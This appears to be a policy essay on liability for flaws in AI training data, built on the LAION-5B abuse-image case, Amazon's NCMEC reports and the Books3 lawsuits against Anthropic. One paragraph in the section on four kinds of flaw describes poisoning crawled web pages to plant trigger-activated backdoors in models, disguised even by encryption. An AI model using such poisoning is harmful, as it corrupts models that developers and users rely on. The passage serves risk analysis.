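# Designing AI liability so that disclosing training data flaws is rewarded rather than punished

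## Flaws in training data and the laws that punish them

Training data are the text, images, code and recordings that a computer processes to set an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Developers, whether companies, universities or nonprofits, usually need so much data that they have to collect it automatically, and some of what they collect breaks the law or makes the model harmful. Copyright law, data protection law and criminal law can then apply, but only if somebody finds the problem and can prove it. A developer that publishes its data or reports a problem supplies that proof against itself, while one that keeps quiet may never be held liable for the same problem. Designing liability for training data is therefore largely a matter of setting penalties so that developers are no worse off for disclosing a problem than for staying silent.

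### How developers gather their data

Many training datasets start with a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, crawls the web and lets anyone download the archives. It does not filter them for copyright status, personal information or quality, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, leaving the filtering to whoever uses them.

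Often that is the curator of a shared dataset, who takes a crawl, removes what looks useless or offensive and publishes the rest. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined one of the largest, DataComp CommonPool, which holds 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl archives of 2014 to 2022. By the time of the study, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets 2.2 million times.

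Developers also buy data under licence, or use material that its owner has released on free terms. Licensed data is hard to publish because owners of high-quality data are unlikely to let a developer post it for everyone to read, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?*. Some developers that publish nearly everything hold the licensed part back. Free terms are often poorly documented, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 96.5% of datasets with a permissive label came without any licence text.

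Other developers have obtained training data without permission. A US judge found that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites. Some developers also train on what their customers type. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training on ChatGPT users' personal data without first identifying a legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

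These streams are then combined. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes "datasets-of-datasets", bundles of hundreds of collections in which the record of where each item came from tends to disappear.

Nobody could read all of this data. Looking at one CommonPool pair every second, without sleeping, would take about 400 years. Curators therefore rely on software, which misses things. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool it uses missed at least 100 million images of real human faces. The curators warned in their documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset".

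### Four kinds of flaw and the law on each

A training data flaw is content in a training dataset, or a way of obtaining it, that breaks the law or makes the resulting model harmful. Four kinds come up often, and each falls under a different body of law.

The most serious flaw is content that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material. Anyone who holds it can be prosecuted, even if they never train a model. LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion image-text pairs, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found such material in it.

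Works copied without permission are far more common, and the developer's only wrong may be how it got them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, but he did not extend that protection to Anthropic's pirated library. The company settled, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars a book for more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press story *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Owners can also claim breach of contract, where a developer ignored a licence or a website's terms of use, and unfair competition, according to *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026).

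Almost any dataset built from a web crawl will have the flaw of containing personal data. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs such data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (2024), which coordinates the national regulators, issued an opinion on AI models at the Irish regulator's request. Under the opinion, a regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase some or all of the data, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024).

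So far these powers have had less effect than their wording suggests. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Italian fine against OpenAI, which had been the only final action of its kind in Europe (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). According to PPC Land, the court ruled that Italy had no authority to judge the company, without clearing it of wrongdoing.

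The last kind of flaw is content that makes a model dangerous, whether or not someone planted it. An attacker can give a future model a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger phrase, by posting documents on websites that crawlers often visit. Zingg and colleagues report that a few poisoned documents can be enough and that attackers can disguise them, even by encrypting the harmful part. Datasets that consist of links are also at risk because whoever controls a linked page can change it after the dataset is published. Even when someone finds a backdoor, it is hard to prove that the developer put it there.

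The law does not fit this flaw well. If the developer misdescribed its model, consumer protection law may apply. If someone is hurt, the claim may fall under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause. The sums available under consumer law can be small. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which private claimants cannot collect.

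### What knowledge costs

US copyright law bases damages partly on what the infringer knew. Instead of proving an actual loss, a copyright owner may ask for statutory damages, an award for each work within limits set by Congress. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, the statute's chapter on penalties, lists the amounts.

| What the court finds | Award per work | Who has to prove it |
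|---|---|---|
| The infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing | as little as 200 dollars | the infringer |
| Infringement, and nothing more about knowledge | 750 to 30,000 dollars | the owner |
| Wilful infringement | up to 150,000 dollars | the owner |

A wilful violation is a knowing or reckless one, and wilfulness usually raises the penalty in other fields of law too. In copyright law, the highest statutory award for copying the same book is 750 times the lowest. Across 482,000 books, the usual minimum totals about 360 million dollars and the wilful maximum more than 72 billion. Anthropic's settlement, at roughly four times the usual minimum per book, is near the low end of that range.

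Wilful copying can also be a crime, if the infringer acted for commercial gain or made copies worth more than 1,000 dollars at retail within 180 days. The copying alone does not prove wilfulness, so a prosecutor needs other evidence of what the developer knew, such as internal emails or the results of a search the developer ran on its own data. A developer that searches, finds pirated books and keeps using them becomes more culpable and creates the record that proves it. A developer that never searched can still plead ignorance, though it risks a finding of recklessness.

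The statute requires courts to waive all statutory damages for a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive that reproduced a work while reasonably believing that doing so was fair use.

### Orders to delete data or models

Losing data or a model can be worse for a developer than paying damages. A US court can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them. Anthropic's settlement requires it to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that it trained no deployed model on them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. European regulators can go further and order a developer to erase the model itself if that is proportionate, which depends partly on whether the developer could retrain it. Lawyers call this kind of forced deletion algorithmic disgorgement.

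Removing a document from a trained model is costly. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" particular data often fail to remove the information fully or damage the model's other abilities, as Longpre and colleagues describe, and the dependable alternative is to retrain from scratch. It is less certain whether copyright law applies to the model as well as the data. When the photo agency Getty Images sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion, a UK court held that the model's weights were not infringing copies because they do not store the training images.

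### Open and closed datasets

An open dataset is one whose contents, or full list of sources, anyone can inspect. A closed dataset can be inspected only by its developer. These terms describe the data, not the model, and many companies release a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, but keep the training data secret. Zingg and colleagues place Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 in this group. Models released with their data, such as OLMo from the nonprofit Ai2 or the Swiss model Apertus, are much rarer among well-known models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, declare their training data in their metadata.

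Some disclosures are partial. If a developer says only that it used "web data", its dataset is still closed, because nobody can tell from that description whether it contains a particular book or photograph. If the developer publishes most of its data and withholds the rest, the published part is open and the withheld part is closed.

### Who receives a disclosure

Who gets the information matters a great deal. The public can read a published description but cannot fine anyone, while a regulator can impose fines and examine data in confidence. An opponent in court wants evidence to support a claim for damages and can use the court's powers to get it, sometimes under conditions. For example, when a US court impounds a defendant's records in a copyright case, it must also issue an order protecting confidential information in them.

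Different audiences also need different kinds of access. Shen and colleagues distinguish a description of the data, a service that answers whether a given document is in the dataset, access to a sample, and access to everything. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on their novel needs at least the yes-or-no service. Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires one. A regulator that wants to check the answers needs the dataset itself. Regulators can also question developers directly. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and the model training connected with them. A developer that answers such questions informs one authority, whereas one that posts its data online informs everyone, including future claimants.

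### Why the same flaw costs more in the open

Suppose two developers train on the same pirated book, but only one publishes its dataset. Anyone can search the published dataset, find the book and bring the result to court. To sue the other developer, a claimant has to infer the copying from the model's behaviour or persuade a judge to order disclosure. Researchers have extracted training text from closed models just by querying them, but a model can retain a text without ever reproducing it, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the text wasn't used. The open developer therefore faces a greater risk of liability, though both broke the same law. Zingg and colleagues think this kind of legal uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data. Shen and colleagues add that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule when complying would expose it to larger claims under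 copyright or privacy law.

### Terms for the remedies

The cost of disclosure is the extra penalty a developer can expect because it published its data or reported a flaw. It depends heavily on the detection probability, the chance that the flaw comes to light without the developer reporting it. The lower that chance, the higher the cost of disclosure.

Some rules reduce the legal risk of disclosing a flaw. They often depend on a self-report, which means telling an authority about one's own violation before the authority finds it. Leniency reduces or removes the penalty in return for a self-report and cooperation. Use immunity prevents a report from being used as evidence against the person who made it, though the violation may still be proved by other means. A safe harbour removes or limits liability for those who meet stated conditions.

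Other rules increase the legal risk of staying silent. A penalty for non-disclosure applies when a developer fails to publish or report required information, whether or not its data contain a flaw. A presumption of use requires a court to treat a work as part of the training data unless the developer proves otherwise.

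## LAION-5B: illegal images found in an open dataset

In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion images with captions. LAION wanted to give other researchers something comparable to the largest image datasets, which companies owned and did not share. Because LAION-5B was public, outsiders could search it, and in 2023 one of them found child sexual abuse material in it. Amazon later reported similar material in a closed dataset, and the two cases show how much openness can hurt a developer.

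### A public list of links

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the dataset from Common Crawl's archives. Their software looked for images with alt text, the short description that a screen reader reads aloud to blind users, and downloaded them. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to discard images that did not match their alt text. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. For the rest, LAION published a table with each image's web address, caption, dimensions and several scores, including one for how likely it was to be pornographic. LAION did not publish the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train a model on LAION-5B had to download them from the original websites.

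The builders knew their filters were imperfect. They tried to remove illegal images automatically, but kept and labelled offensive ones so that users could decide what to leave out. They recommended the dataset for academic research only and asked users to report anything the filters had missed. They also expected publication to improve the dataset, since outsiders could audit one of that size for the first time.

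Companies trained models on LAION-5B anyway. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2023), reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, helped pay for the dataset. Midjourney, another image generator, was also trained on parts of it. Google told 404 Media that it had used only LAION-400M, an earlier, smaller dataset, and only for a research model that it never released. Google's researchers had audited LAION-400M and judged it unfit for public use.

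### How outsiders searched it

The first warnings came from people browsing the list. In August 2022 someone told Hugging Face, which hosted a copy, about an entry whose caption suggested child abuse. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and they had removed the entry. The AI researcher Alex Champandard, who thought the response was far too slow, tipped off the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online services.

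David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, began investigating the tip in September 2023. Thiel mainly used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse images. The first sample produced no matches. Thiel then used LAION's published captions and scores to choose entries that seemed more likely to be illegal, and found matches. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports many hundreds of known abuse images, as well as new candidates that outside organisations then verified. In all, Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

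Those are small numbers out of 5.85 billion, but the real total was probably higher. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were already dead, and an image that nobody has catalogued will not match any list of known images. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said his "gut feeling" was that the total might be two to five times what the search found.

Outsiders could find the images only because LAION had published its table, which let Champandard read the captions and Thiel follow the links. Thiel expected people to treat the finding as a problem with open-source models, but suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees. Fortune (2023) noted that the Stanford team scanned no other dataset for the report, so other public collections may contain such images too.

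LAION also held many of its discussions in public. In 2021 its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote on LAION's chat server that distributing a link to such an image might be illegal and that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media quoted the message when Thiel's report appeared. In court, the message could help show that LAION knew about the risk, which matters when wilfulness raises the penalty. If a company's engineers have the same conversation on a private server, a claimant will usually need a court order to read it.

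### Searching for images that are a crime to hold

Thiel's team checked the images without looking at them, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They submitted web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images itself, and sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view them. US researchers often rely on Canadian colleagues because Canadian law makes exceptions for research. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that gets abuse images taken offline, may download and keep them under an agreement with prosecutors. At Purdue University in Indiana, two researchers have law enforcement status and do this work in a secure police facility.

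These arrangements exist because the criminal law is strict. In the United States it is a federal crime to view, search for or possess such images, even by accident, according to 404 Media. That description may be too broad, since Thiel says the laws usually target more intentional conduct, but he also says nobody was sure how they applied to someone with a thousand illegal images among almost six billion.

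A developer that scans its own data has a harder problem than an outside researcher because it normally has the images on its own computers. If it finds a match, it learns that it possesses something illegal. US law requires online service providers to report apparent abuse material once they become aware of it, but does not require them to look for it. It is less clear whether a nonprofit that publishes a list of links counts as a provider, or whether the links themselves are illegal.

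So a developer has a legal reason not to look for illegal images. Bryce Westlake, a forensic scientist who spoke to 404 Media, said that dataset makers are in a "no win situation" because people will accept only a dataset with no such images, which is impossible. Westlake thinks dataset makers would therefore rather nobody knew about the images. A bill in the US Congress would protect developers who scan for them.

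Thiel's report also affected everyone who had downloaded the images. He told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset "absolutely" had abuse material, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. After that, a company that kept its copy would have struggled to claim it didn't know about the material.

### Withdrawal and a cleaned version

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. LAION (2023) described this as a temporary precaution. It added, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that the GDPR required the immediate deletion of such data.

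LAION complained that it heard about the problem from Bloomberg one day before publication, when Stanford had known of it for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that there had been no contact with LAION before the release. Security researchers usually warn the owner of a faulty system before publishing. LAION's complaint is fair, because with earlier notice it could have withdrawn the links sooner. However, the last person to report an entry had waited seven months for an answer.

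The cleaning took eight months. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre gave LAION 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with fingerprints of its own images, so its staff never had to open a suspicious link. It happened to have its own fingerprints because it had computed them in early 2023 to protect users from attackers who might swap the images behind the links.

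LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed, and published the result in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It also removed links to 399 images that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then. But the bound applies only to images that child protection organisations already knew about. Most of LAION's matching also used fingerprints that recognise only exact copies, so it could miss an edited version of a known image. Thiel's guess of two to five times the Stanford count includes images that would not be on any list, so the two estimates do not really conflict.

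Cleaning the dataset did not fix the models already trained on it. An old version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed easy to download until Runway removed it in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

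### Does publishing the list spread the images?

One objection to open datasets is that LAION gave anyone billions of web addresses, some of which led to abuse images. Cleaning the list in public could make things worse, because anyone with the old version could compare it with the new one and identify the removed links. Thiel began the project hoping to remove the bad entries but ended it thinking that websites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download.

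LAION solved the problem by removing far more than it needed to. The less strict of its two new versions leaves out about 65 million pairs, which hides the few thousand suspicious links among tens of millions of others. Users who still have the old dataset can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal. LAION also asks people to state their affiliation before downloading Re-LAION-5B, so the new dataset is a little less open than the original.

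I find the case for publication stronger, though not by as much as LAION suggests.

The images were on the web before LAION linked to them, and a closed developer that crawled the same pages would have collected them too. Stanford reported the addresses it found to the Canadian centre and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, so that the images could be removed from the sites hosting them. LAION withdrew and cleaned the dataset only because someone could search it.

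LAION could have avoided most of the harm by checking the dataset before publishing it. Thiel thinks LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while building the dataset, with help from a child safety organisation. A developer can send suspicious links to a hotline and publish the rest, which is roughly what LAION eventually did. Outsiders can then search the published data for anything the developer missed.

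### Personal data and copyright in open image datasets

Openness also let Hong and colleagues audit CommonPool, which overlaps heavily with LAION-5B. They examined part of the dataset and extrapolated to get their estimates of résumés and unblurred faces. The number of unblurred faces is less surprising because even a good detector misses a huge number of faces across billions of images. In the curators' own test, their detector found about 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.75% for a commercial tool from Amazon.

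Users can also switch off the blurring when they download the images, and the published table marks where each detected face is, which could help someone collect faces. The curators say that CommonPool is for academic research and do not condone its use in deployed models, but they released the table under a licence that allows commercial use.

People who find themselves in such a dataset have little recourse. When someone discovered their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting them was responsible. CommonPool's host offers a tool for finding and removing personal information, but people will only use it if they already suspect they are in the dataset. People cannot search a closed dataset for their information. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool, because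 companies often do not disclose their training data.

LAION's openness also exposed it to copyright claims. In April 2023 the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his photographs from its datasets. LAION sent him an invoice for $979, saying his copyright claim was unjustified. Kneschke sued in Hamburg, where LAION relied on a copyright exception for research, and the courts ruled for LAION at first instance and on appeal.

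A research exception partly offsets the legal risk of disclosure. LAION was easy to sue because its list was public, but a nonprofit that gives its dataset away can also show that it works for research more easily than a company training a commercial model in secret can. The exception covers only copyright, so it would not have helped LAION with the abuse images or the medical records.

### Amazon's reports from a closed dataset

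Amazon also trains models on data from the public web, and it scans the data first. In 2025 it reported 1,098,047 items to NCMEC as possible child sexual abuse material, all of which it had removed before training. Amazon's AI division accounted for most of the approximately 1.5 million AI-related reports NCMEC received that year, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). More than 12,000 other reports concerned training data.

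Amazon's reports did not include where the images came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with the reports. Other companies sent far fewer reports, but with enough detail to pass on to the police.

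NCMEC could not check the reports either, because they contained neither the files nor their fingerprints, according to an update in Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. For six months, outsiders did not know what Amazon was reporting. None of its reports concerned AI-generated material, but NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for generative AI, and the New York Times took the first figures, released in July 2025, as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

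Most of Amazon's reports did not concern abuse images. Amazon had set its scanner to flag anything remotely similar to a known image, and NCMEC learned only in January 2026 that this produced many false matches. In April, after Senator Chuck Grassley had opened an inquiry, Amazon (2026) told him that its staff had reviewed the reports and found that 99.6% were false positives. The staff confirmed 4,376 images, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. Outsiders cannot check these figures because they have never seen the dataset.

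Amazon had also said in January that it lacked the information an actionable report needs. A representative told NCMEC that its systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). By April, Amazon had found web addresses for some of the confirmed images and given them to NCMEC. By August, its staff were reviewing matches before reporting them, and its reports included the source addresses and the files, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon could have done much of this from the start.

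The two datasets may have been similar to begin with. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of public items, so its rate of 4,376 confirmed images is probably close to LAION's 2,236 links in 5.85 billion. The comparison is rough because Amazon counted what it removed before training, while LAION counted what its filters had let through.

The consequences were much less similar. LAION lost its main dataset for eight months and had to clean it in public. Amazon kept its dataset private and continued training. It faced hostile press coverage and a Senate inquiry, but only because it had scanned its data and reported what it found, and a company that never scanned would have avoided both.

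Amazon is partly to blame for this because it sent a million reports that nobody could use. But it had little reason to do better under US law, which requires providers to report the images they know about but does not specify what a report must contain. Other companies' statements are no easier to check. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it searches its training data and has not reported any such material from it. Meta did not comment on whether it had found any.

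## Books3: lawsuits built on published lists of training data

LAION won the copyright case over its open dataset, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that began with Books3, an open dataset of 196,640 pirated books. Anthropic's researchers had written in a paper that most of their data came from a larger collection containing Books3, and three authors based their complaint on that sentence. The settlement paid for millions of other pirated books, which Anthropic had never announced and which came to light during the case, but not for the copies in Books3.

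### How pirated books got into The Pile

Books3 began as a response to a closed dataset, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that a group of authors filed against Anthropic. OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 referred to collections called "books1" and "books2". Shawn Presser, an independent developer, suspected that books2 was all of Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library that a US court had ordered to shut down in 2015. In October 2020 he released Books3 as a public counterpart, containing a copy of every book on Bibliotik, a file-sharing site for pirated ebooks.

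EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, included Books3 in The Pile, an open dataset of more than 800 gigabytes that combines 22 smaller ones. Its researchers said they wanted books for work on long texts and coherent storytelling. In The Pile's datasheet, a document describing the dataset's contents and sources, they disclosed that Books3 consisted almost entirely of copyrighted works. Presser later wrote that he had released Books3 despite a "fear of copyright backlash".

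The authors quoted all of this to argue that Anthropic knew it was using pirated books. The dataset's creators had documented it honestly, which made its users look more culpable. Where the law imposes higher damages for knowing infringement, a developer may be better off using a badly documented dataset.

Journalists could also examine Books3, and in 2023 The Atlantic ran articles by Alex Reisner on the writers whose pirated books were in it and on Meta's use of it to train AI. That August, after copyright complaints, Books3 disappeared from the "most official" copy of The Pile, though other copies stayed online. Zingg and colleagues note that books have also been removed from RedPajama, another open dataset. The removals did not help companies that had already said they trained on The Pile.

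### From a research paper to a complaint

In December 2021 Anthropic's researchers published a paper describing a dataset "most of which we sourced from the Pile", with 32% "internet books". In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to the news site Proof News that the company had used the Pile for Claude. The next month the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, claiming that "internet books" is industry code for pirated books.

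The rest of the evidence was already public. EleutherAI's paper listed Books3 as part of The Pile, and Presser had named Bibliotik as the source of Books3. Most files in Books3 contain the book's title, so authors can check for their own work. The plaintiffs complained that Anthropic was "particularly secretive" about Claude's training data, but they needed little more than a sentence from its paper and a reply to a reporter.

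Other copyright owners have made the same argument against other companies. *Cambronne v. Anthropic Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that Apple's models relied on The Pile and Books3, and that Nvidia used The Pile to train its NeMo language models. It also alleges that Nvidia directly contacted Anna's Archive, a pirate site. A description of training data would be unlikely to mention such a contact. In *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Dunning and Bepko (2026) expected motions during 2026 that could decide a separate case against Nvidia.

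An author must work much harder to show that a model was trained on their book when the developer has published nothing about its training data. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained on 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. They split the books into 13,962 paragraphs and had the model try to pick out each original from a set that also contained three paraphrases written by another AI model. They showed the options in all 24 possible orders, so that a habit of answering "A" could not distort the score. If a model identifies originals more often in older books than in books published after its training data ended, it was probably trained on the older ones.

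A score of 0.5 means the model's answers do not separate older books from newer ones at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on paywalled text. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54 and GPT-4o Mini 0.56, both close to chance.

That is decent evidence against GPT-4o, but it is weaker than an admission. The score is based on 24 books, and its margin of error runs from 0.60 to 0.96. GPT-4o Mini may have trained on the same books and remembered less. The test also cannot show where a developer got a book. All the O'Reilly books were in LibGen, but OpenAI could have gotten excerpts elsewhere on the internet. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, also has a stake in the result. Rosenblat and colleagues call the results preliminary and think such tests can put pressure on developers to negotiate but are not enough alone.

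### What the lawsuit uncovered

Once a US lawsuit is under way, each side can demand documents and answers from the other, in a stage called discovery. The authors' complaint had traced Anthropic's books to Books3 and mentioned LibGen as a suspected source of OpenAI's. But according to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Anthropic had also downloaded books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, both much larger collections. It did so after Ben Mann, a co-founder, had downloaded Books3 knowing that the books were pirated.

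| Collection | Copies downloaded | When | How outsiders learned of it | Covered by the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 196,640 | January or February 2021 | Anthropic's paper and its spokesperson | no |
| Library Genesis | at least 5 million | June 2021 | the lawsuit | yes |
| Pirate Library Mirror | at least 2 million | July 2022 | the lawsuit | yes |

The dataset Anthropic had acknowledged therefore accounted for less than 3% of the company's pirated copies. Anthropic had already held the LibGen books for six months when its researchers wrote about The Pile in December 2021.

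The evidence also showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books. The company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept them. Alsup held that bad faith did not affect whether the copying was fair use, though it would matter in deciding whether any infringement was wilful. A jury might well have found the infringement wilful.

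Discovery did not reveal everything. When the authors asked what other uses Anthropic had made of its library, the company replied that the request was too broad. It handed over a spreadsheet showing which data had gone into which models, then demanded it back. Alsup counted the gaps against Anthropic because a defendant that claims fair use has to prove it. This works a little like a presumption of use, but only against a developer that someone has already managed to sue.

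If Anthropic had never named The Pile, the authors who sued would have had a much weaker complaint, and the LibGen downloads might still be unknown. Naming one flawed dataset gave them a way to look for others. A developer with several flaws in its data therefore has to consider its liability for all of them when it decides whether to disclose one, and that total can far exceed the penalty for the disclosed flaw.

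The evidence can also lead to further suits. In January 2026, music publishers already suing Anthropic over other alleged infringements filed a second case. The *Anthropic complaint* (2026) accuses the company of downloading their compositions from pirate libraries and names Amodei and Mann personally as defendants.

### Training and piracy

Alsup ruled on training and piracy separately because he treated each kind of copying as its own use. He found training fair because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. Anthropic had also spent many millions of dollars on print books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. He found that fair too, because each scan replaced a print copy that the company had bought and then destroyed.

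Alsup treated the pirated copies differently. Anthropic had put them in a permanent library and kept them even after deciding never to train on some of them. He held that this was a separate use that later training could not excuse. He also doubted that a developer could justify downloading a pirated book it could have bought, even if it trained on the book at once and then deleted it. But he did not need to decide that question, which remains open.

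Days later, another judge in the same court took a more lenient view of piracy. In Kadrey v. Meta, authors argued that Meta could not claim fair use for training Llama on books from pirate websites. Judge Vincent Chhabria thought the source of the books did "not move the needle", because the training was highly transformative and the authors had not shown that it harmed their sales. Dunning and Bepko noted in April 2026 that no federal appeals court had yet ruled on AI training and fair use.

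Under either ruling, a US developer that buys its books faces much less legal risk from naming them. Some risk remains because Alsup's decision on training applies only to the three authors who sued, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains, and other copyright owners can still bring the same claim.

### Who received the money

To sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, the authors needed the court to certify that group as a class. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup certified a class for LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror but refused one for Books3. The two large libraries came with catalogues that listed authors, titles and ISBNs. Books3 had much less complete records, so it would have been too hard to work out who owned the copyright to each book.

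Anthropic objected that matching millions of files to their owners would be a nightmare, but it had needed to identify the books for its own purposes. It had removed duplicates to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted passages, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Its models also had a "performance hit" when it stopped training on pirated books, so it needed to know which books to buy as replacements. Keeping careful records is good practice for a developer, and here the records helped make a class action possible.

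Without the large libraries, the authors' case would have covered only the five works they had in Books3 between them. Even at the maximum of $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, that comes to $750,000, one two-thousandth of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Other authors in Books3 could also have sued, but each would have had to bring and pay for a case.

Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, published the settlement terms that September. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains why Anthropic would settle after winning on the training question. Damages at the maximum for wilful infringement could have exceeded the company's value.

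The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million copies. Some copies were duplicates, and the class included only books with a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration. Owners of unregistered books receive nothing. The $1.5 billion averages about $214 per copy across all the copies.

Owners claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%, compared with about 10% in a typical class action. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved the settlement but cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed work. The author and publisher usually split that sum equally if their contract is still in force.

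Two groups of lawyers appealed over their share of the fees, and a class member appealed over the excluded books and the size of the payments. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were still expected in the week of 23 November 2026. These were for $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of the total. The rest will follow once Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund, which the Authors Guild says is due within 30 days of the company's stock market listing in November.

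Anthropic also faces separate suits from about 100 authors and publishers who left the class and can ask for full statutory damages.

### Did the lawsuits make developers secretive?

Many people who build open datasets think the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from disclosing their training data. In June 2024 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI brought together 30 researchers and practitioners to discuss how to publish training data. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), which presents the results, reports that both companies and public-interest developers now share less about their data, and that the threat of litigation is a common explanation. It contrasts the earlier openness about Google's T5 and Meta's LLaMA 1 with how little the public knows about the data behind today's most popular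 models. But it describes lawsuits as only "one of several factors".

This is testimony from people who are not neutral, though they know the problem first-hand. EleutherAI had published The Pile, and its Stella Biderman helped lead the paper. Zingg and colleagues also blame legal uncertainty, but they review other people's research and do not measure the decline in open data. The finding that 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data is a single count, so it cannot show a trend or explain one.

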